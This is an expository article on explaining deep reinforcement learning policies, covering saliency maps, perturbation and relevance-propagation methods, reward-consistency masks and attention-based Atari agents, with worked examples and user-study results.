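# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies: attention maps, state sensitivity and counterfactual trajectories

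## What it means to ask why a policy acted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often using millions of adjustable weights. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists Go, StarCraft II, robotics and finance among the areas where such agents have done well. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network chooses, and training does not produce them either. Training adjusts the weights until the actions earn reward, and any weights that earn it will do. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to work out afterwards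 why the agent acts as it does.

### How an agent learns by reward

At each time step $t$ the agent receives a description of its situation, $s_t$, and picks an action, $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the function that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action open to it. Where the actions form a short list, such as "brake" and "go", the network has the same build as an image classifier, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, points out. The observation goes in, passes through some layers, and comes out as one raw score per action. These scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

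$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the sum runs over all actions. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities the same. The agent draws an action at random with these probabilities. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the network usually outputs a mean instead, and the agent samples around it.

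A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards, and a rollout is a trajectory that someone produces by running the policy. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent's next three rewards are 0, 0 and −10, with none after that, its return is $0.9^2 \times (-10) = -8.1$. The −10 for the crash counts about a fifth less because it comes two steps after the next reward.

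Chance enters both through the policy and through the environment, so the same state can lead to different returns. The state value is the average return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value is the average return if the agent first takes a particular action and follows its policy after that:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \,\big|\, s_t = s\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, s_t = s,\; a_t = a\big]$$

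$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes, and the second formula splits the return into the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Both kinds of value are properties of a policy in an environment, and anyone with a simulator could approximate them by running the policy from $s$ a few thousand times. Many agents also compute their own estimates of these values, and those estimates can be wrong.

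That estimate has a job in training. In the common actor–critic design, the actor is the part that chooses actions and the critic is the part that estimates value. After a rollout, one simple version of the training procedure changes the actor's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,\big(G_t - \hat{V}(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\hat{V}(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen action more likely. If the return beat the critic's estimate, the weights move that way, and if it fell short they move the opposite way. Nothing else about the situation enters the update, in particular no information about which part of the input ought to have mattered. (In many versions the critic's estimate for a later state also stands in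 for rewards that have not yet arrived.)

Some agents have no separate actor. The Deep Q-Network of 2015, which played Atari games, estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its outputs look like logits but are predictions of return, so adding 5 to all of them would leave the choice of action unchanged but raise every predicted return by 5. Anyone explaining a network's output has to know whether it is a logit or a predicted return.

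The policy's inputs also need to be defined carefully. The environment state is the full condition of the world, and the agent may see only part of it. The usual interface to Atari games can supply the game as a picture of 160 by 210 pixels or as the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, according to *ToyBox* (2018), a reimplementation of Atari games for testing agents. An explanation of a decision would look very different depending on which of these the agent received. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, while the memory holds numbers that no player ever sees. OpenAI warns that formulas often use $s$, for state, where they should strictly use an observation, because the agent has no access to the state itself. This does no harm if the agent sees everything, but otherwise an explanation that cites a hidden part of the state, such as the ball's exact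 speed, may be citing something that never reached the network.

### The action, the return and the prediction

"Why did it do that?" can be a request to explain several different things. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action in a given situation. Outcomes are the measurable consequences, chiefly the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, made by the agent or an outside observer.

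In their example, a self-driving car navigates by following arrows on road signs, which also give the distance to the destination. At the first junction the arrow points right and the car turns right, so the arrow explains the action. But a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length, so the arrow doesn't explain the outcome, which is the total distance the car travels. The car never uses the distance on the sign to steer, but an observer who wanted to predict the rest of the journey would look at it first.

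Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse because both concern the return. Beechey and colleagues distinguish them using a game of tic-tac-toe in which both the agent and its opponent play perfectly. Every such game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero from every position the agent can reach. Suppose the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Those marks are important to the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose. But they don't affect the prediction, which is a draw whatever the board looks like.

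They say that much earlier work left it unclear which of the three it was explaining. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for each of the three among the agent's inputs. The three-way distinction is useful even without Shapley values, because it shows how a correct explanation can answer the wrong question. For example, a picture of which pixels affect the critic's output explains a prediction, and it may be a poor guide to what influences the actor's choice of action.

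Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or a single action, and reports that researchers have not agreed on any one scheme. These categories differ in how much of the agent's behavior they cover. They can be combined with the division into action, return and prediction, since one can ask about any of those three at a single step or over a whole game.

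### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

Many of the tools for explaining neural networks come from image classification, where the network labels a photograph and the label has no effect on which photograph comes next.

The point of an action often lies in its later effects. A chess player may give up a knight to reach checkmate six moves later. Highlighting the squares that most influenced the move may be accurate and still leave the sacrifice looking like a blunder. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods carried over from single decisions can reveal what influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. A policy network that does no explicit planning also need not contain any forecast of the checkmate. Training may have made the move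 likely because it tended to lead to wins, in which case the purpose a human observer sees in the move lies in the training history, not in the computation at that step.

The policy also has a hand in choosing its own inputs. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the chance of each starting state and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ the chance of each next state. The policy appears in every factor of the product, so a different policy meets different states. An agent that always keeps to the left of a corridor leaves behind rollouts with no evidence at all about how it would react to the wall on the right. And a regularity in its rollouts may reflect where it goes, and not what it responds to.

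de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can mislead. They studied policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, without any reward. Their opening illustration is a network that learns to drive from camera images in which the dashboard is visible. A lamp on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the lamp is on, which fits the recordings very well and is useless on the road, where the lamp stays off until something brakes.

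Their experiments added the same trap to standard test tasks. In Pong, they displayed the previous action on the screen as a small symbol. A policy trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. They also reproduced results by Wang and colleagues for driving in the video game GTA V. A policy with access to the car's past positions had a lower, and therefore better, perplexity on held-out recordings than one without (0.834 against 0.989). When driving, however, it covered a shorter distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

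Reward-trained agents are less prone to this failure because they train on states that their own actions bring about. But they can still learn to rely on a coincidence that holds throughout training.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about explaining policies comes from games such as Pong and GTA V, gridworlds (small boards on which an agent moves from square to square) and simple control tasks. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, uses a commercial basketball game and five standard test games, including Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) reviewed 59 papers and found some of the methods working only on simple models. It warned that an explanation that holds in an Atari game might fail in one with more actions and more serious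 consequences. Later work still uses small games. Beechey and colleagues' examples include Mastermind with two-letter codes and Minesweeper on a four-by-four board.

Small games are convenient for testing explanations, and they also let a researcher compute the true values, set up any position and check an explanation against the facts. The evidence from them is therefore often clean, but how far it applies to an agent in a hospital or on a motorway is mostly a guess.

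### A policy that brakes at a warning light

A small invented example shows the difficulty. An agent driving a vehicle has two inputs. $O$ is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 if the road is clear, and $L$ is 1 if a warning light is on and 0 if it is off. In training, $O$ and $L$ are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the episodes. Each episode lasts one step, in which the agent either brakes or goes. The reward is −10 if the agent drives into an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

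The policy has a brake logit of $4L - 2$ and a go logit of 0. With the light on, the probability of braking is $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$, and with the light off it is 0.119. Training contains only two situations:

| Situation in training | Brake logit | Probability of braking | Return if it brakes | Return if it goes | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, light on | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | −10 | −1.19 |
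| Clear road, light off | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 1,000 training episodes, this agent would meet about 500 obstacles and brake for about 440 of them. On the 500 clear roads, it would stop needlessly about 60 times. Its average return is −0.60, while an agent that decided by coin toss would average −2.5. An agent that always braked would do better still, scoring 0, because the reward does not penalize needless stops. But this agent's policy looks sensible, and someone watching it would very likely say that it brakes for obstacles.

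The policy does not respond to the obstacle, since $O$ does not appear in its formula. But because $O$ and $L$ are always equal in training, a policy with a brake logit of $4O - 2$, which reacts only to the obstacle, would act with exactly the same probabilities in every training episode. The same is true for any other pair of weights that add up to 4, as in $2O + 2L - 2$. We therefore cannot tell these policies apart from more training footage. More training of the same kind would not help either, because each update of the simple kind given earlier changes both weights by the same amount and so preserves any initial difference between them.

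The three targets can depend on different inputs here too. The agent's probability of braking depends only on the light. The return also depends on the obstacle, since going incurs a penalty of 10 only if something is in the way. A critic that had learned the correct value of −1.19 for the first situation could have based it on the light, the obstacle or both, regardless of which inputs the actor uses.

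This invented case is similar to a published one, the dashboard lamp of de Haan and colleagues, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still presents as a classic example of causal confusion. Their lamp comes on because the car brakes, whereas the warning light here comes on with the obstacle, before the agent has done anything, so there is no feedback from the agent's own actions.

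Anyone can see from the formula that this policy depends on the light. A trained network has millions of weights instead, and its good behaviour fits several explanations equally well, so it is unclear what the network reacts to.

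## Measuring which inputs change the action

One way to measure an input's effect on the action is to change that input and run the network again. With an obstacle ahead and the light on, the braking policy stops with probability 0.881. Switching off the light but leaving the obstacle lowers the probability to 0.119, while removing the obstacle but leaving the light on keeps it at 0.881. A saliency map collects the results of many such trials and colours each part of the input by how much it affects the output. Saulières finds that most methods that explain a single action by the importance of its inputs produce saliency maps.

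Saliency methods differ mainly in what they replace the original pixels with, and that choice affects the saliency map. The replacement isn't obvious because a patch of a Pong screen, unlike a warning light, has no "off" setting.

### The gradient

The cheapest method considers a change too small to see. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain it as a straight-line approximation. Near a given picture $s_0$, the network's estimate of the value of action $a$ is roughly

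$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top} s + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_0}$$

where $s$ is the picture written out as a long list of pixel values. Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the output changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. The sizes of these entries make up the map. The same calculation works for a logit or for the critic's estimate, and a single backward pass through the network gives the answer for every pixel at once.

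For the braking policy, the derivative of the brake logit is 4 with respect to the light and 0 with respect to the obstacle. The derivative of the probability of braking is less helpful because it shrinks as the probability approaches 1. With the light on, its value with respect to the light is $4 \times 0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.42$. A more decisive policy, with a brake logit of $20L - 10$, depends on the light far more strongly, but its probability of braking is so close to 1 that the derivative is only 0.0009. Dimming the light slightly would barely change that probability, while switching it off would reverse the decision. The gradient doesn't show this reversal because it only describes the effect of small changes to the current picture.

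With real images, a second problem is that the change that raises an output fastest is usually a scatter of slightly altered pixels that looks like nothing in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argue that this makes gradient maps of Atari agents so hard to read, and they wanted a change with a physical meaning instead.

### Blurring one spot at a time

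The simplest way to change the input is to cover part of the image with a grey square, but a network may react to the square's own colour and edges. The grey might, for instance, make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues instead blur the area, which removes detail and adds very little.

They first make a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t, \sigma_A)$, with a blur width of $\sigma_A = 3$. Then they mix the copy with the original:

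$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t, \sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a smooth bump centred on pixel $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25, so it fades out over several pixels. The result is the original frame, blurred around that pixel. If the Pong ball is there, the blur spreads out its pixels and makes its position uncertain.

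The network then runs on the altered frame. Let $I_{1:t}$ be all the frames up to now and $I'_{1:t}$ the same frames with the last one blurred at $(i,j)$. Writing $\pi_u$ for the logits and $\hat{V}$ for the critic's estimate, the two scores are

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2, \qquad S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{V}(I_{1:t}) - \hat{V}(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

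The actor's score adds up the squared changes in the logits of all the actions when part of the frame is blurred. In the published images, the actor's map is blue and the critic's is red. The agents' input is 80 by 80 pixels, so blurring at every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame. The researchers instead blurred at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs.

Some consequences of the formulas are easy to miss in the pictures. The score uses logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. But only the differences between logits affect behaviour, so in a game with six actions, a blur that raised every logit by 5 would score $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 25 = 75$ without changing what the agent does. The blur also changes only the latest frame, while these agents keep information from earlier frames in memory. A low score for the ball therefore means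 that the newest view of it adds little, but the policy may still depend on where the ball was a moment ago. Blurring a flat black area doesn't change it, so empty space scores zero even if the agent moves because the space is empty.

The braking policy has no image to blur, but the score can be computed for any change to the input. At $O = 1$ and $L = 1$ the brake logit is 2 and the go logit is 0. Flipping the light takes the brake logit to −2, so the light scores $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4^2 = 8$. Setting the light to one half, which is more like a blur, takes the logit to 0 and gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. Flipping the obstacle gives 0. Both changes to the light correctly rank it above the obstacle, but its score depends on the size of the change. In a real game, the same problem makes it risky to compare objects of different sizes, since a blur that nearly erases a small ball hardly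 alters a wall of bricks. A half-lit light also never occurred in training. The policy's formula still gives a sensible output for it because the formula is linear, but a trained network might not.

### What the maps of Atari agents showed

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor–critic agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout for 40 million frames each. All three agents beat human baselines by a wide margin. The researchers then made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted what stood out.

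The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After studying the saliency maps, the researchers concluded that the agent had overfit to this one opponent and had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable. From ordinary footage, they had thought that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the maps, almost nothing but the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, not even the ball. After the kill shot, saliency centred on the ball.

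Gameplay footage of Space Invaders did not make clear whether the agent targeted single aliens or sprayed shots at dense groups. In the saliency videos, one alien became salient to the actor first, and then to the critic as the shot and its reward drew near. The researchers interpreted this as the agent taking aim. Saliency maps of half-trained agents lacked this pattern and centred on the shield in front of the ship.

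Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The agent seemed to enter a tunnelling mode within a single frame, rather than treating the site of the tunnel as salient from early in the game. In one example, the critic's saliency map is nearly empty, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall becomes salient and stays so for the next 70 frames.

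The Pong interpretation is the most ambitious because it infers from a dim patch on a map how the agent would perform against other opponents. The agent's memory could also explain the dim patch, since a network that has followed the ball for several frames may need little information from the next one. A few games against a different opponent would have tested the claim directly, but the researchers report none. Such tests are rare in the field. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Atrey and colleagues in which only 7% of such claims had any experimental check.

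The maps were arguably more useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents had high saliency on the corridors, which change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, and none on the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the game's rewards. They found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of exactly zero, which explained why the ghosts were not salient. In the driving game Enduro, saliency was high on the distant mountains instead of the car that the agent needed to avoid.

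They also tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, but they note that the policy may be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance, not just to changes in memory.

### The hint pixels

To test the maps on a case with a known answer, the same researchers built agents that cheat. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the action to which a strong expert agent assigned the highest probability. One group of networks learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames. A control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline.

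The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by behaviour alone. The saliency maps separated them clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels bright for the overfit agents. The agents learned by copying an expert, as in de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment, but here the extra symbol shows the right answer. The result is good evidence that a blur map can reveal a dependence on a small, isolated part of the screen. It is weaker evidence for cases where the misleading cue overlaps with the useful one or where nobody knows what to look for.

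The researchers then showed Breakout clips of one overfit and one control agent to 31 students at Oregon State University, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of clips the students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

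The rise for the control agent was from 11 of the 31 students to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of students said the overfit agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because its maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

Everyone saw the plain clips first, and no group watched plain clips twice, so some of the change could come from a second look. I doubt this explains much of it, since several students wrote that they had switched after noticing the "green dots".

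### Removing whole objects

A blur acts on places, while people tend to think in terms of things. Iyer and colleagues therefore remove one object at a time. A program first finds the objects by sliding a small reference image of each kind across the screen and looking for matches. It then paints over one object with the background colour, which gives an altered state $s_o$, and the object's score is

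$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Unlike the squared scores of the blur method, this score can be positive or negative. A ghost gets a negative score and counts as a "bad" object if removing it raises the predicted return, while a pellet counts as a "good" object if removing it lowers that return.

The researchers count $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k + 1$ would do because the original picture only needs one run. Preparation takes more effort than these runs, because somebody has to supply the reference images. An object that nobody listed can never appear on the map, so the method would have missed the hint pixels unless the experimenter already suspected them. The method also assumes that a screen without the object is a fair comparison, but the agent never encountered a Ms. Pac-Man screen without Pac-Man.

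In a test with 40 participants, people matched these maps to the right video clip 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the maps did not help them predict Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw the maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. Results varied between trials. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the dots. In another, the screenshots worked better.

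### Effects specific to the chosen action

Removing part of the input can change the value of every action, or only the values of actions the agent rejected. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows both problems in a single chess position, where the program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes white's position much worse whatever white plays. They also mark a black pawn as important, although removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive and doesn't change the value of the chosen move.

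Their method, SARFA, gives a high score only if removing a feature hurts the chosen action $\hat{a}$ relative to the others, and leaves the others in much the same proportions. The first part turns the action values into shares and measures how far the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

Here $s'$ is the altered state. If the loss of the queen lowers every value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. For the second part, the method leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining ones in the same way, and compares them before and after the change. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is

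$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

This is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, and it is low if either of them is low.

SARFA is defined for action values, but the same arithmetic works on the braking policy's logits. Flipping the light gives $\Delta p = 0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$. There is only one other action, so its share of the remaining probability is 1 before and after the flip, which makes $D_{KL}$ 0 and $K$ 1. The light scores 0.86 and the obstacle 0. Setting the light to one half instead of flipping it lowers its score to 0.55. SARFA therefore still depends on the size of the change, though less steeply than the squared score, which fell from 8 to 2.

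The score also depends on the units of value. Measuring chess positions in hundredths of a pawn instead of pawns would multiply every $Q$ by 100 and greatly change the shares, although the program would choose the same move. If removing a feature makes the chosen action more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the formula no longer gives a sensible score, so features that count against the move need separate treatment.

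Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with or without a map of the important pieces:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur-style score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object-style score of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The SARFA maps clearly helped. The last row contradicts the paper's text, which describes those maps as marginally better than none, while the numbers show them to be far worse. The study measures how good the maps are as chess hints, and a map could point to the pieces that matter for solving the puzzle without matching what Stockfish's calculation depended on.

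The paper that introduced the method lists three further limits, which the blur and object methods largely share. Removing pieces cannot show the importance of an empty square, some removals produce impossible positions (the kings had to be exempted), and changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. The braking agent shows how serious the third limit can be. Suppose its brake logit were 2 if either the light or the obstacle is present and −2 if neither is. In training it would behave exactly as before. At $O = 1$ and $L = 1$, flipping either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still present. Both therefore score 0, although the decision depends on nothing else. Only flipping the two together gives the score of 8.

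### Passing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't require choosing a replacement for the pixels. It works backwards through the network, dividing the output among all the input pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, contrast this with the gradient, which describes how the output would change if the pixels changed, rather than how much each pixel contributed to it.

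A neuron $j$ takes in values $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies them by weights $w_{ij}$, and adds them up. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, each neuron below receives a share in proportion to its contribution $q_{ij}$, and then adds up what it gets from all the neurons above:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

A common choice is to let $q_{ij}$ be $x_i w_{ij}$ where that is positive and 0 otherwise. Since each neuron hands on exactly what it received, the pixel scores add up to the output:

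$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

With the light on and an obstacle ahead, the brake logit is 2. The light contributes $1 \times 4$ and the obstacle $1 \times 0$, so the rule assigns the whole 2 to the light. With the light off and the road clear, the logit is −2, but both inputs are 0 and contribute nothing, so the rule divides zero by zero. This agent usually goes because the light is off, and the rule cannot credit the light for that.

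Atari screens raise the same difficulty, because the black background has the value 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with it by using $q_{ij} = w_{ij}^2$ in the lowest layer, which ignores the input's value. Under that rule the unlit lamp receives the full −2. Users of the method must therefore still decide what absence means, but they do so by choosing the propagation rule. The scores' correct total is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since countless other ways of dividing the output would add up too. The method needs just one forward and one backward pass per picture, but it requires full access to the weights.

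Their agents were Deep Q-Networks, so the maps explain the predicted return of the best action. In Video Pinball, the flippers had no relevance at any point in the game. The agent controlled the ball only by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It first steered the ball four times through a pipe at the top right, which earns an extra ball, and during this phase the icons that count the passes were relevant. After the fourth pass, the icons stopped being relevant and the pipe at the top left, where the agent could score indefinitely, became relevant instead. A careful viewer could have noticed the unused flippers without the maps, but the role of the icons would have been much harder to guess.

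Late in a game of Breakout, the agent missed the ball while its paddle was half hidden at the right edge of the screen. The paddle's relevance in the maps dropped to almost nothing, and the agent kept choosing to move right. Because the paddle could go no further, the picture stayed the same and the agent repeated its choice, so only a random action could restart the game.

Later work has tied such maps more closely to behaviour. Beylier and colleagues used relevance propagation because it gave sharper maps than gradients and took less computation than repeated perturbation. By the end of training in Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in two algorithms of the Deep Q-Network family, against about 20% in two actor–critic algorithms. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Deep Q-Network algorithms' scores collapsed, at times almost to zero, while the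 actor–critic algorithms played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the four. Gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture, and a perturbation method all confirmed the heavy reliance on bricks. Comparing agents on the same pictures also removes much of the problem with object size, since the bricks are equally large for all of them.

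### Explaining the network or the agent

All these methods start from the network's output. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that this explains a neural network rather than an agent pursuing reward. They call the usual approach action matching, because it looks for the features that keep the action the same. Steering a car left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid a collision and earn the same reward, yet action matching treats the difference as something to explain. Conversely, an agent that moves right to catch a ball may get the same explanation as one that moves right to dodge a ball.

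Their alternative looks for the features that keep the reward the same. A second network produces a mask $m_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplies the picture by it. The original policy then acts once on the full picture and once on the masked one, and the mask network earns

$$\tilde{r}_t = -D\Big(R\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big),\; R\big(s_t, \pi(m_t \odot s_t)\big)\Big)$$

where $R$ is the environment's reward and $D$ measures the difference between the two rewards. A mask that let everything through would match perfectly and explain nothing, so the training also penalizes the mask's total size. Because nobody can take a gradient through the environment's rewards, the mask network itself has to learn by reinforcement learning. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps.

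Yang and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right of its lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line, while reward matching highlighted mostly the right white line. When they deleted the yellow line from the road, the car's return hardly changed. It fell slightly when they deleted the left line and sharply when they deleted the right one. They call the attention to the yellow line redundant, a kind of overfitting to exact actions.

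But their measurements suggest that the yellow line does influence the steering. Actions chosen from masked pictures differed more from the original actions without the line, and less with two extra yellow lines. They also retrained the car on roads with no yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted one, which they take as proof that the highlight is spurious. That doesn't follow, since a network can react to a marking that was absent from its training. The evidence fits a simpler account, in which the yellow line affects the action but has little effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues would call the first an explanation of behaviour and the second an explanation of outcome, and both can be correct.

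Reward matching can also miss important inputs. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps carry any reward, so nearly all actions earn the same reward over a single step, and the method has to look many steps ahead to detect a difference. The braking agent has the same problem on a clear road. Switching the light on makes braking far more likely, but the reward is 0 either way, so reward matching would give the light no importance there, even though the light alone determines how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching is better for predicting what the agent will do.

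## Reading an agent's attention and how it changes in training

The methods so far probe a finished network from outside. Researchers can also build the agent so that one step of its computation is easy to display. An attention layer assigns a weight to each part of its input before combining the parts, and these weights form the attention map. The agent already computes the weights in order to act, so the map requires no extra computation. Many papers also use "attention" to mean saliency, which measures how strongly an output depends on an input. An attention map shows only how a layer weighted its input, and further tests are needed to find out whether the heavily weighted parts affected the action.

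### An agent that reads the screen through a bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues built such an agent for Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). A vision network turns each frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with 128 numbers in each cell. The network has a memory, so these numbers can also depend on earlier frames. The first 8 numbers in each cell form its key, which helps determine how heavily the agent reads the cell. The other 120 form its value, the content the agent reads.

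Neither the key nor the value reliably records where on the screen the cell lies. The agent therefore appends the same 64 numbers, which depend only on the cell's position, to both. These numbers are called the spatial basis. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, one of these numbers is $\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w)$, where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set how quickly the cosines vary across it.

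A second network with a memory chooses the actions. Its state from the previous step passes through a small network that produces four queries, each a list of 72 numbers, which is the length of a key with its position attached. The current frame has no part in the queries, so they depend only on what the agent has already seen and done. Each query $q^n$ then produces its own attention map $A^n$ and its own answer $a^n$:

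$$\tilde{A}^n_{ij} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A^n_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde{A}^n_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde{A}^n_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

The first formula is the inner product of the query and the cell's key $K$, so a cell scores highly if its key matches the query. The second is a softmax over the 540 cells, so the weights add up to 1. The third is the weighted sum of the values $V$, where $c$ indexes the 184 numbers of a value with its position attached. The action network takes the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and outputs the logits and the value estimate.

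The sum over space is the bottleneck, reducing 540 cells of 184 numbers each, or 99,360 numbers, to 184. If the weights were equal, a bullet in one cell would contribute 1/540 of the answer and would be almost impossible to detect. To use such a detail, the agent has to concentrate its weight on that cell, which is why the map is worth looking at. The sum also discards the order of the cells, so the answer contains an object's position only because the spatial basis is part of the value.

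Each query has one part that matches content and another that matches position, and a cell's score is the sum of the two matches. Mott and colleagues coloured the attention maps by which part contributed more. In the driving game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon and then followed oncoming cars by their content, while another mostly attended to a fixed area in front of the player's car.

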